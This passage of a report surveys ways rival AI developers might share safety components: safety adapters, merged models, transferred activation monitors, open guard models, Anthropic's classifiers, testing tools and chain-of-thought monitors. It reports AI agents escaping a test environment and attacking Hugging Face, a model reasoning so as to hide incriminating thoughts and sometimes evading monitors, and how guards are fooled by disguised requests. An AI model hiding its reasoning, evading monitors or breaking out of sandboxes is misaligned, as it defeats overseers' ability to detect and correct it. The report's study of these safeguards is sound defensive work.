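They made one adapter for each of five open models and tried it on four fine-tuned versions of that model. These are the results on one set of harmful requests for the versions trained to judge whether film reviews are positive:

| Model | Harmful answers after fine-tuning | Harmful answers with the adapter | Accuracy on reviews, before and after |
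|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56% | 35% | 95.9%, 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 55% | 32% | 95.5%, 95.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62% | 46% | 95.5%, 95.1% |
| GLM-4-9B | 25% | 14% | 95.5%, 94.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 49% | 48% | 95.9%, 95.8% |

Across all the tasks and safety tests, fine-tuning raised the share of harmful responses by an average of 7.7 percentage points, and the adapter then lowered it by 11.5. On average, the models ended up somewhat safer than before fine-tuning, with almost no loss of accuracy. But two models in the table remained more harmful than they had been originally: Qwen3-1.7B, which had started at 34%, and Llama-3-8B, which had started at 41% and whose adapter did little. Four of the five models still complied with about a third or more of harmful requests, so the adapter could only be one safeguard among several.

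*HyperSafe* (2026) presents a method that restores safety while the model is running, and reports much better results for Llama-3-8B. Across 12 fine-tuned versions held out during development, on average no more than 0.1% of responses were harmful on each of three sets of requests. The experiments fine-tuned their models differently, so the gap in results doesn't show exactly how much better the method is. But it suggests that the poor Llama result came from a weakness of one adapter, not a limit of the model.

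Both methods would suit companies that fine-tune the same open model, each on its own private data.

### Moving an update to a different base model

An adapter trained on one base model doesn't work directly on another. Even within a single company, every new base model makes the old adapters obsolete. *LoRA-X* (2025) addresses this problem for closely related models by restricting an adapter during training so that it only strengthens or weakens features the base model already has. This made it possible to move image styles between related versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, without further training.

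*Cross-LoRA* (2025) tries to move an adapter between different families of language models, namely Qwen, Llama and Gemma. It finds the main directions in each model's parameters and aligns them, then uses the alignment to convert the adapter. The method needs no training data, which helps if the original data are private or lost. But whoever does the conversion needs the parameters of both base models, so two rivals with secret models would have to give these to each other or to someone they both trust.

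Rinaldi and colleagues compare what the two models do instead of comparing their parameters. They run the same inputs through both and record the activations, the numbers each model computes internally while processing an input. For each layer they then find the rotation that best lines up the activations entering A's layer with those entering B's, and another for the activations leaving it. If T_in and T_out are these two rotations, A's update τ_A becomes

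τ_B = T_out τ_A T_inᵀ.

In the earlier example, where B's model had medicine and explosives the other way round, the rotations would swap the two positions, so the update would make B's model refuse the right questions.

On the eight image tasks, the converted update raised the wider model's average accuracy from 58.8% to 66.6%. Ordinary training on the same tasks raised it to 90.4%, so the conversion delivered about a quarter of that gain. This is a useful head start for an ordinary skill, but it would be disappointing for safety, since a model that had learned only a quarter of its refusals would still answer many dangerous requests. The image results measure task skill rather than safety, so they show only that part of an update can transfer between models. Rinaldi and colleagues also report improvements in language models.

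*GRAFT* (2026) takes the less ambitious approach of training the old adapter further on the new model. This requires data for the new task, so B would still need the safety data that sharing parameters was supposed to replace. *GRAFT* also describes an earlier method that uses the old model and synthetic examples to train a new adapter. With that method, B would train on A's output instead of receiving A's parameters.

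### Merging models

Merging combines several finished models into one, usually by averaging their parameters. Federated learning also averages parameters, but repeatedly during training rather than once at the end. If the models started from the same original model, averaging their parameters is the same as adding the average of their task vectors to that original. Ilharco and colleagues found that a model made by adding two image task vectors kept 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialised models, but adding eight lowered this to 91.2%.

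Averaging can dilute safety in the same way. In the three-parameter example, safety training raised the second parameter by 0.30. Suppose three companies merge their versions of the model. Two have kept that change, but the third company's fine-tuning has pushed the parameter 0.30 below its original value. The average change is 0.10, so the merged model keeps a third of the safety change. Hammoud and colleagues (2024) found that one unsafe model can make the merged model less safe.

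Merging a safe model with its own base model can also make it less safe. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged the finished versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their base models in various proportions. As the base model's share grew, scores on a test of toxic language fell to about the base models' level, between 43% and 60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The paper argues that such a merge adds no new danger because anyone can already download the less safe base model, but this wouldn't apply to a frontier developer that keeps its base model secret.

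Later remedies make preserving safety a requirement of the merge. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method that merges selected layers rather than the whole model. *AlignMerge* (2025) measures and limits how far a merged model drifts from a designated safe model. In its examples, simple averaging produced borderline answers that were not toxic enough to trigger a refusal but differed from what the safe model would have written. AlignMerge stayed closer to the safe model without copying its worst behaviors, such as refusing to discuss protests at all.

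Members of a pool that used this remedy would have to agree on which model to use as the safe one. If one member's model gives medical advice freely and another's always refuses, that choice would set the policy on medical advice for both.

### Transfer through activations

A safety monitor can check a model's activations for signs of a problem. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results. A high total might mean that the text is toxic. To use model A's probe on model B, a developer needs to know how B's activations correspond to A's. Suppose A's first activation, a₁, always equals B's second, b₂, and A's second, a₂, is always three times B's first, b₁. If A's probe computes 2a₁ − a₂, the developer can get the same score from B by computing 2b₂ − 3b₁.

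Lee and Kondor (2026) explain in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* why such a simple correspondence might exist. A language model computes a score for every token by multiplying its final activations by a matrix. If two models of equal width always produce the same scores, then under fairly mild conditions their final activations h and h′ must be related by h′ = Mh + c, where M is a fixed matrix and c is a fixed vector. If the scores agree only approximately, the relation is also approximate. The theorem makes transfer between competing models plausible but doesn't guarantee it, because these models give different answers and often have different vocabularies.

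Lee and Kondor then tested the idea on real models:

1. They trained 11 monitors on labelled examples in Qwen2.5-7B, for problems such as toxic language and jailbreaking (attempts to get round a model's safeguards).
2. They kept only the directions in Qwen's activations that affected at least one monitor's score.
3. They ran the same unlabelled texts through Qwen and a second model, and recorded both sets of activations.
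4. They fitted a linear map between the two sets.
5. They used the map to apply Qwen's monitors to the second model, and used labelled examples from that model only to check the results.

The receiving models included a larger Qwen model and Mistral-7B, from a different company. As a control, they also tried a model with random parameters. The scores below give the chance that a monitor ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

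| Monitor | Qwen2.5-7B (original) | Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral-7B | Random parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Harmful content | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Sentiment | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Moderation | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.51 |

Most of the monitors worked nearly as well on Mistral as on Qwen. But the jailbreaking monitor, the one a developer worried about deliberate misuse would want most, lost most of its usefulness. Lee and Kondor don't claim that every transferred monitor can be used without more testing.

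For toxicity and sentiment, the transferred monitors did at least as well as new ones trained on 500 labelled examples from the receiving model. But most developers could easily label 500 toxic sentences. Transfer would be much more useful where examples are dangerous or rare, such as requests for help with biological weapons. The experiment can't show whether it would work as well in those cases.

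The choice of map also matters. Lee and Kondor tried to transfer a privacy-violation monitor that they had left out when building their map. On Mistral it scored 0.68, compared with 0.93 when transferred with a map of all the activations. They see an advantage in this, because their narrower map gives a warning when a monitor falls outside the problems the map was built to cover, and the broader one does not. But the broader map produced the better monitor, so a developer with a few labelled examples to check the result might reasonably prefer it.

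The transferred monitors also influenced the receiving model's output by choosing one of eight answers it generated for each of 461 prompts. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B's rate of compliance with harmful requests fell from 39.5% to 19.8%, and Mistral's fell from 73.8% to 58.4%. With the monitors in place, Qwen refused 6% of harmless requests and Mistral refused 5%. This method changes no parameters, but generating eight answers takes about eight times as much computation as generating one, and Mistral still complied with most harmful requests.

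Researchers have also transferred steering vectors between models. A steering vector is a list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations, for example by making the model more or less likely to refuse a request. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) fitted a map between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two Google models of different sizes. A steering vector transferred from either model to the other had the same effect as one made in the receiving model. This is encouraging but weak evidence for transfer between rival developers' models, because the two models belong to one family and the charted results average only 15 samples at each steering strength.

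*Turning the Spell Around* (2025) swapped safety vectors between Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B without a map, since the two models have the same number of activations per layer. Both models became safer without losing much general ability, and the smaller model did better with the larger one's vector than with its own. This is surprising if models of different sizes arrange their features differently, and the paper leaves the explanation to future work. The two models come from the same company, and similar training may have led to similar arrangements.

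The receiving developer may not have to handle any dangerous material. *PRISM* (2026) maps between smaller and larger models from the same family, and fits that map only on harmless inputs. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) does the same for image generators, so only the first model needs unsafe examples. If this proves reliable, one developer could keep its most hazardous data private and still help another recognise the same dangers.

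### What rivals with secret models could use

Frontier developers generally train their own base models and keep them secret, so they lack the common origin that makes parameter transfer work best. Their options are roughly these:

| Method | What A gives B | What B does with it | Common base model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector or safety adapter | Parameter changes | Adds them to its own parameters | Yes |
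| Merging | A whole model or its full task vector | Averages it with its own | Yes |
| Converted update | Parameter changes, and activations on agreed inputs or the base model's parameters | Converts the changes, then adds them | No |
| Activation map | A monitor or steering vector, and activations on agreed inputs | Reads or changes its own activations | No |
| Distillation | Answers, or the probabilities behind them | Trains its own model to imitate them | No |

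The methods in the first two rows require models with a common origin, which rules them out for most frontier developers. A could create a common origin by giving B its base model, but it would then be giving away most of what makes its product valuable in order to share a small part of its safety work.

Even without the base model, the shape of the parameter changes reveals the size of A's layers and, if the changes cover the whole model, the number of layers. If A computed the changes from a round of RLHF, they also contain some of what makes the model helpful. A could reduce this by isolating the safety-related changes, as Bhardwaj and colleagues did, but it would have to check that nothing else remained.

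According to the survey of merging methods, subtracting a safety vector from a safe model can recover an unsafe one. This is a risk only if attackers have the model's parameters. Even then, the vector may not save them much work, because Bhardwaj and colleagues needed only 100 harmful questions to make their unsafe copy.

Activation maps seem a better fit for rivals, because A can keep its parameters private and B can use the monitor without retraining. A still has to reveal its activations on the agreed texts, which might help B imitate A's model if there are enough of them. A secure enclave like those used for double-blind testing could in principle fit the map without showing either side the other's activations, but pilots so far have only used enclaves to run tests on models. B would need to refit the map whenever either company replaced its model, which frontier developers do every few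 months.

Distillation constrains the designs of the two models the least. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) studies whether safety that one model learned during its initial training can pass to others through distillation and survive later fine-tuning. Its experiments use small open models, including Llama-3-8B. Distillation is commercially difficult for competing companies because training on a rival's answers can transfer the rival's capabilities along with its safety. The sponsors of the Banks–Schiff bill want to stop Chinese companies from acquiring capabilities this way. A could limit the exchange to answers to harmful requests, but it would then be sharing safety data again.

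The largest language model with a reported size in these experiments has 32 billion parameters, and most have fewer than 10 billion. Companies that build on open models of that size could share safety adapters now. For frontier developers, the activation results justify a trial between two proprietary models, though they would not need to exchange activations if they used a text-only classifier.

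## Experiments on safety components that work outside the model

A guard model needs only the main model's input and output text, so the same guard can protect models with entirely different parameters.

### One request, two checks

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. With a guard model on both sides of the main model, the request takes this route:

1. The developer's software sends the question to the guard model.
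2. The guard, usually a small language model itself, returns a label such as "safe" or "unsafe", often with a category. Some guards return a score instead, and the developer decides how high a score leads to a refusal.
3. If the label were "unsafe", the software would send a standard refusal and the main model would never receive the question. This question is safe, so the software passes it on.
4. The main model writes its answer as it would without a guard.
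5. The guard checks the question and answer together. A warning about which products to keep apart passes, but instructions for producing a toxic gas should not.
6. The software shows the user the answer or replaces it with a refusal.

The guard divides the text into its own tokens, so it can work with both developer A's model and developer B's even if their vocabularies differ. If A publishes the guard's parameters, B can run it on its own computers, and A learns nothing about B's model or customers. B still has to trust that A left no backdoor in the guard, and either accept A's idea of what is harmful or find a way to change it.

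### Fixed categories and written policies

Several companies have released guard models that anyone can download:

| Guard model | Maker and year | Built on | Parameters | What it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Meta, 2024 | Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1 or 8 billion | Fixed categories |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta, 2025 | Llama 4 | 12 billion | Fixed categories |
| ShieldGemma | Google, 2024 | Gemma 2 | 2, 9 or 27 billion | Fixed categories |
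| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba, 2025 | Qwen3 | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | Fixed categories |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI, 2025 | gpt-oss | 20 or 120 billion | The developer's own policy |

Guards with fixed categories learn them during training. According to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 has 14 categories based on those of MLCommons, while ShieldGemma has four: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate speech and harassment. A developer using ShieldGemma who also wants to stop privacy violations would have to train it further or add another guard.

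Qwen3Guard is slightly more flexible. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes three labels, "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe", so a strict developer can block controversial content and a lenient one can allow it. Developers still can't use these labels to set their own rules about what kinds of content to forbid.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy along with each text and checks whether the text breaks the policy. Companies can use the same model with different rules, so a chemistry education company could allow questions about toxic gases that a children's app maker forbids. Developers can change the rules in hours instead of weeks, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. The model also writes out its reasoning, so staff can check which rule it applied.

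Letting each member write its own policy suits a pool well, because members can share a guard without first agreeing on rules for medical advice or sexual content. But each member then has to write a good policy. *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper on a rival guard, reports that gpt-oss-safeguard came without a default policy and had to be given one for testing. Two companies that both use gpt-oss-safeguard may therefore have very different protection.

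Applying an unfamiliar policy is also harder and slower than applying familiar categories. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model when a subject is too nuanced for small classifiers, a developer has few labelled examples, or label quality matters more than speed. TechInformed reports OpenAI's warning that a classifier trained on a large labelled dataset can still do better on some complex risks. In OpenAI's own test with several policies, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard was right 46.3% of the time and GPT-5 43.2%. These figures aren't comparable with the detection rates of ordinary guards, but they suggest that applying several policies at once is difficult even for large models.

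OpenAI developed gpt-oss-safeguard with help from ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox set up in 2025 with $27 million. ROOST helped identify what developers needed, tested the model and worked on its documentation. It also runs a community for people who use open models to protect online services. It plans to offer policy templates, test data and software for human moderators, so that smaller platforms don't have to build everything themselves.

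The policy templates could be as useful as the guard, since a small company may have no one who can write good rules about self-harm or weapons. Cooperation is easier for ROOST than for a pool of frontier developers, because most of the companies ROOST wants to help run online platforms and don't compete with OpenAI or Google in training large models.

### What independent tests found

Most published figures for guard models come from their makers. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, who do not sell guards, tested 33 systems from 17 developers in *BELLS-O* (2026). Some were specialised guards, and others were general models instructed to judge whether a text was harmful.

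For the basic test they used 1,400 requests, 100 in each of 11 categories of harm and 300 harmless ones. They also tested the systems on harmful and harmless answers. Three systems were among the best on both tests:

| System | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers blocked | Delay per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | 94.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.1–0.2 seconds |
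| gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% | 0.3% | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.7–0.8 seconds |
| Ministral 3B | 92.9% | 1.7% | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.4 seconds |

Qwen3Guard is the only specialised guard of the three. Its two checks together would delay an answer by about a third of a second. The general model gpt-oss-120b, from which OpenAI made the larger of its gpt-oss-safeguard models, would add about a second and a half. Across all the systems, specialised guards caught about as much as general models and were typically five times faster. A developer without a safety team could therefore get good basic protection from a free guard.

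The false alarm rates are probably too low, because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline cases such as a nurse's question about a fatal dose, which is harder to classify than a request for a cake recipe. A guard that makes no mistakes on 300 harmless requests could also have a true error rate of up to about 1%. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a guard that catches 95% of harmful requests and blocks 1% of harmless ones would block about ten harmless requests for every harmful one.

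The guards did much worse when Waibl and colleagues disguised the requests. Specialised detectors flagged a median of 50% of harmless requests disguised in the same ways, compared with 14% for general models. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, caught 95% of the harmful requests but also flagged 82% of the harmless ones. It seems to have responded more to the disguise than to the content. Waibl and colleagues counted flags on harmless requests as errors, though someone who wants to block every disguised request might not mind them.

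Using a newer or larger general model as the guard mostly reduced false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of the harmless disguised requests, down from 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, but it caught only about one percentage point more of the harmful ones.

Waibl and colleagues also found a flaw in their own test. Ministral 3B scored highest in the first run, at about 97%, but they realised that a related model had written some of the harmful requests. When they paraphrased those requests, Ministral's score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores hardly changed. Guards may detect a related model's style as well as the harm in what it writes. If members of a pool used models from the same family to write test questions and to guard their products, they could easily overestimate their protection.

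Good results in one language also don't guarantee good results in another. Llama Guard 3 supports eight languages, including Thai but not Vietnamese or Indonesian, whereas Alibaba claims that Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects. A guard may still work better in some supported languages than in others. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) tests Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and several commercial services on Southeast Asian languages and cultures. Developers should test another company's guard in their customers' languages before adopting it.

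### A classifier its owner keeps

Anthropic protects its Claude models with safeguards called Constitutional Classifiers, which other companies can't install. Anthropic trains them on many examples that a language model writes from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is allowed. For example, Claude may help with college chemistry homework but not with making certain chemical weapons.

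Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the classifiers reduced the share of successful attacks from 86% to 4.4% in tests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare a later implementation of the same design with three successors:

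| Design | Running cost (first design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that sees both together | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| A small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| An activation probe, then a text classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

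The last two designs use little computing power because a quick first check screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a better classifier. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing power but doesn't lead to a refusal. In the final design, the first check is a linear probe on Claude's activations. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a text classifier. Anthropic estimates that the whole system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

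The evidence for lower cost is much stronger than the evidence for better security. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the first design, then two, five and one in the next three. The designs also protected different Claude models, and finding one more weakness in the final design would have doubled its rate.

These figures also give a rough estimate of the extra cost of making a safety component portable. The probe works only on the model it was trained on, so Anthropic couldn't just give it to a competitor. The two-stage design without a probe uses only text, so it could protect any company's model, but it costs about eight times as much to run. A competitor could avoid much of that extra cost by training a probe on its own model, or perhaps by adapting Anthropic's probe with an activation map.

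Anthropic has reasons not to share even the text classifier. The classifier is a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, so sharing its parameters would mean sharing a version of a commercial model. Attackers could also use a copy to practise evading it. If Anthropic instead offered the classifier as an online service, competitors would have to send Anthropic their customers' conversations. Anthropic has published the method, so another developer can avoid these problems by building its own version, but it would have to pay for its own training data and testing.

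### Test tools as shared components

Software for testing models can be portable in the same way. In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, released a free testing framework, Inspect. A tester supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for giving them to a model and a way of scoring the results. Inspect handles the communication with the model, so the tester can run the same test on another company's model by changing a setting.

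A question-and-answer test works with any model that accepts and returns text. Tests of agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, also require a model that can use tools such as a web browser or a command line. Neither kind of test requires access to the model's parameters.

Anthropic's Petri, released in 2025 and built on Inspect, automates more of the work. A tester describes a situation in ordinary language, for instance that the model works for a company and finds evidence of fraud. One language model, the auditor, plays the user in a long conversation with the model under test and simulates the company's files and tools. A third model then scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. The model under test has to hold a conversation, follow background instructions and use the simulated tools.

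A developer gives up little by sharing such a tool, since a rival can use it without either company seeing the other's model. But the results depend on the auditor and the judge, so two companies' scores are comparable only if both used the same versions. Published scenarios can also end up in training data, as published test questions do.

Models sometimes recognise that someone is testing them, and this can change how they behave. A tester who can read the model's reasoning is more likely to notice that it has recognised the test.

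### Monitors that depend on readable reasoning

The most ambitious shared component would be a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought for signs of planned misconduct. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why this might work and how developers could lose the ability to monitor models this way. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta contributed to the paper, so it is also an example of rivals working together on safety.

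A model's reasoning may be readable because models tend to think out loud even when they don't need to, and because on hard problems they have to. Today's models produce one token at a time, and for each token information passes up through the layers once. A result from the top layers can return to the bottom only as written text. If a model has 60 layers and each can do one step of a calculation, a problem with 600 steps, each depending on the one before, takes at least ten passes, so the model has to write down some intermediate results.

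Models learn from human writing, so they normally write their reasoning in human language. A monitor built for one company's model could therefore also read the reasoning of another company's model, without the companies agreeing on a technical format. But the written reasoning may be incomplete, and some harmful acts need little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues recommend using monitoring in addition to other safety measures.

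A model's reasoning can become less readable, for example when training rewards the reasoning for looking good, as Anthropic and OpenAI did by accident, or when a new design lets the model think longer without writing anything. Korbak and colleagues ask developers to agree on standard ways to measure how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, publish the results for each model, and consider them before training or releasing it.

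*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a measure that developers can share. It is a prompt that lets any capable language model score whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether that reasoning contains everything needed to reach the answer.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's documentation calls this a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

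OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. This is encouraging, but if the monitors relied partly on Astra's chain of thought, some of the drop could be due to them missing more of its misbehaviour.

Part of the public argument was about Astra's design. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI used recurrent depth, in which text passes through the same block of layers several times before the model writes anything. In the earlier example, a model that ran its 60 layers ten times could complete all 600 steps without writing an intermediate result.

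OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company cares deeply about monitoring, and he and other OpenAI researchers said it had limited the method to keep the reasoning legible. He expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to such designs. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki also co-wrote the 2025 joint paper. OpenAI followed one of that paper's recommendations by publishing the decline. It is harder to judge from outside whether the company gave the decline enough weight before releasing Astra.

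Later research supports Pachocki's expectation. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models which are better at predicting text also reason better without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. They call both measures imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) also report, based on the UK AISI's tests of models before release, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated.

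Sharing monitors therefore requires readable reasoning, which individual developers have commercial reasons to give up. Kahn cites studies in which recurrent models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Hidden reasoning is also harder for competitors to copy through distillation. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard with precise technical specifications. If a developer believes its rivals will abandon readable reasoning for cheaper models, it has less reason to keep paying for its own.

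Monitors can also look at what a model does. OpenAI's system first uses activation probes, then models that review reasoning and tool use, and then agents that investigate the full record, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The probes are specific to OpenAI's models, but any company could use a monitor that reads records of commands and web requests.

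OpenAI tested the system on the records of a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In this replay, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI already knew about the attack when it expanded its monitoring, so the replay is weaker evidence than a new case would be. In September, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, and the system flagged it within 15 minutes.

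### If everyone uses the same guard

When many companies depend on one component, anyone who finds a way past it at one company can use the same method at all the others. Suppose five developers use different guards, each guard misses 5% of attacks, and the misses are unrelated. An attack would then get past all five guards about three times in ten million. If the developers shared one such guard, an attack would succeed against all five developers 5% of the time.

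But a criminal who wants help with a weapon needs only one model to comply. With five unrelated guards, about 23% of attacks would get past at least one of them, compared with 5% for the common guard. Sharing is therefore worse when the danger is many systems failing at once, but better when one failure is enough to cause harm. This calculation assumes that the common guard is no weaker than the others. Attackers would have more reason to study it, and they could do so privately if its parameters were public. But several developers together could spend more on one guard than each could alone.

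Separate guards also fail together more often than the calculation assumes. Waibl and colleagues found one kind of disguise that 17 of 19 systems missed more than half the time, although different companies had built them. Some guards also share training data or a base model. *TRACE* (2026) lists HH-RLHF, a public data set from Anthropic, as part of the training data for both Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard models up to version 3. Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard, a guard from 2026, are both built on Qwen3. A developer that switches from one of these guards to another may gain less diversity than it expects.

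Combining different kinds of safeguard seems to work better than combining similar ones. Cunningham and colleagues compared pairs of classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from attempts to get harmful information out of Claude. An activation probe paired with a text classifier made more independent errors than two text classifiers did, stopped more attacks, and used less compute. Both text classifiers came from Anthropic, so classifiers from different companies might differ more. Still, the result suggests that developers could share a text classifier and each add a private probe to their own model. An attacker who had practised on the shared classifier would then still face a probe that no one outside the company could examine.

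A shared guard also makes repairs easier, because when one developer finds a flaw, all of them get a new version. This helps only if the others install it promptly and someone is responsible for maintaining the guard. A company that releases a model once and moves on may not take that responsibility.

### What a filter can't repair

A guard can stop a dangerous answer, but the main model can still write it. A thief who copies the model's parameters can run the model without the guard, and so can anyone who downloads an openly released model.

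Guards are also built mainly to prevent misuse by people. A misaligned agent may do damage, such as deleting a company's files, without breaking any rule against content like hate speech or weapon instructions. Waibl and colleagues left loss of control over AI out of their categories because it doesn't apply to tests of this kind, so a good score in their test isn't evidence of protection against loss of control. OpenAI's overview of Astra describes the model's own alignment as the primary lever for preventing misaligned behaviour and monitoring as an additional layer.

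An error in training the main model needn't affect a safety component outside it. A developer that discovers such an error may need weeks to retrain the model but could change a guard's written policy the same day. The guard's records can also help with retraining, because every harmful answer it blocks is an example of what the main model still gets wrong. Developers could share both the guard and these examples, though each would still have to retrain its own model.

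## The record of what developers have shared

A developer has pooled something only if another developer could use it afterwards. Open guard models and free testing software count because any company can download them. Rivals have also shared warnings and money through the Frontier Model Forum, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models. Two more ambitious arrangements, a standards body and an accord with the White House, were still mostly promises in early December 2026.

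### Warnings between competitors

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit with six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). It started in July 2023 with a mandate to set up a secure way of exchanging safety information, but its members didn't sign an information-sharing agreement until March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, its staff spent about a year working out with the companies' experts and lawyers what members could share and what legal protection they needed. Much of the work therefore came before members shared anything under the agreement.

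The agreement is voluntary and covers three categories of information. The forum gives examples of each, and the last column adds what a receiver would need in order to use them:

| Category | Examples | What the receiver needs |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities and flaws | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data | A way to try the same attack on its own model |
| Threats | Possible attackers, technical traces of a break-in | Records in which to look for the same traces |
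| Capabilities of concern | Skills useful for weapons or cyberattacks, and the ability to act autonomously | Similar tests of its own model |

These technical conditions are easy to meet. Two companies can exchange jailbreaks even if their models share nothing but the ability to accept text, though some of the attacks may work less well on the receiver's model.

Before the agreement, the forum had tried a more modest arrangement, in which it notified researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models. Anthropic and OpenAI gave up almost nothing, since they were making the information public anyway.

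The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have since gone further and shared all three kinds of information, including security vulnerabilities, whole collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. Sharing a collection of jailbreaks is a real contribution, because it gives rivals the results of testers' work and reveals where the developer's own model is weak. The forum has also used the exchanges to prepare test data and written guidance on requests that could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose, such as some questions about biology or computer security.

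The agreement limits what receivers may do with the information. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. For example, a member may use a jailbreak shared by a rival to generate training examples that close a known gap in its own model's safety, but not to improve its product in general.

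This rule is meant to address the worry that sharing safety information will help rivals build more capable models, but it must be hard to enforce. Suppose developer A tells developer B how testers got A's model to perform unexpectedly well on a hacking task. B's engineers can't forget the technique when they return to ordinary programming tasks, and A can't easily find out whether they used it there.

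### What outsiders can check about the forum

The agreement is unpublished, so the public knows it only through the forum's descriptions. The forum says the first year's exchanges led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it gives no figures and doesn't describe any of the improvements. An outsider can't tell how many warnings members sent each other, or whether one company supplied nearly all of them. The companies pay for the forum, so its favourable assessment is weak evidence of how well the exchange works.

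Some of the secrecy is justified, since a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But attackers would learn very little from totals. The forum could publish the number of warnings, as the Lantern programme does for its signals, along with how many members had sent at least one and how many warnings led to a repair.

The forum also wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies a government after a serious event. It argues that companies would share less if joining an exchange could create a legal duty to report. This is a good argument when applied to near-misses and early warning signs, which companies could easily keep to themselves. It would be a poor reason to keep an actual accident within the industry, and the forum doesn't use it that way. The forum describes reporting to governments as a separate mechanism that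 should exist alongside the exchange, and says in its slides for a NIST workshop that it has no role in mandatory reporting.

The agreement might not have revealed the error that both Anthropic and OpenAI made in training their models' reasoning. Such an error could count as a "weakness" that compromises a model's safety, but the forum's examples of weaknesses are all ways of attacking a model. Members that read the category narrowly would have no reason to report a mistake in their own training.

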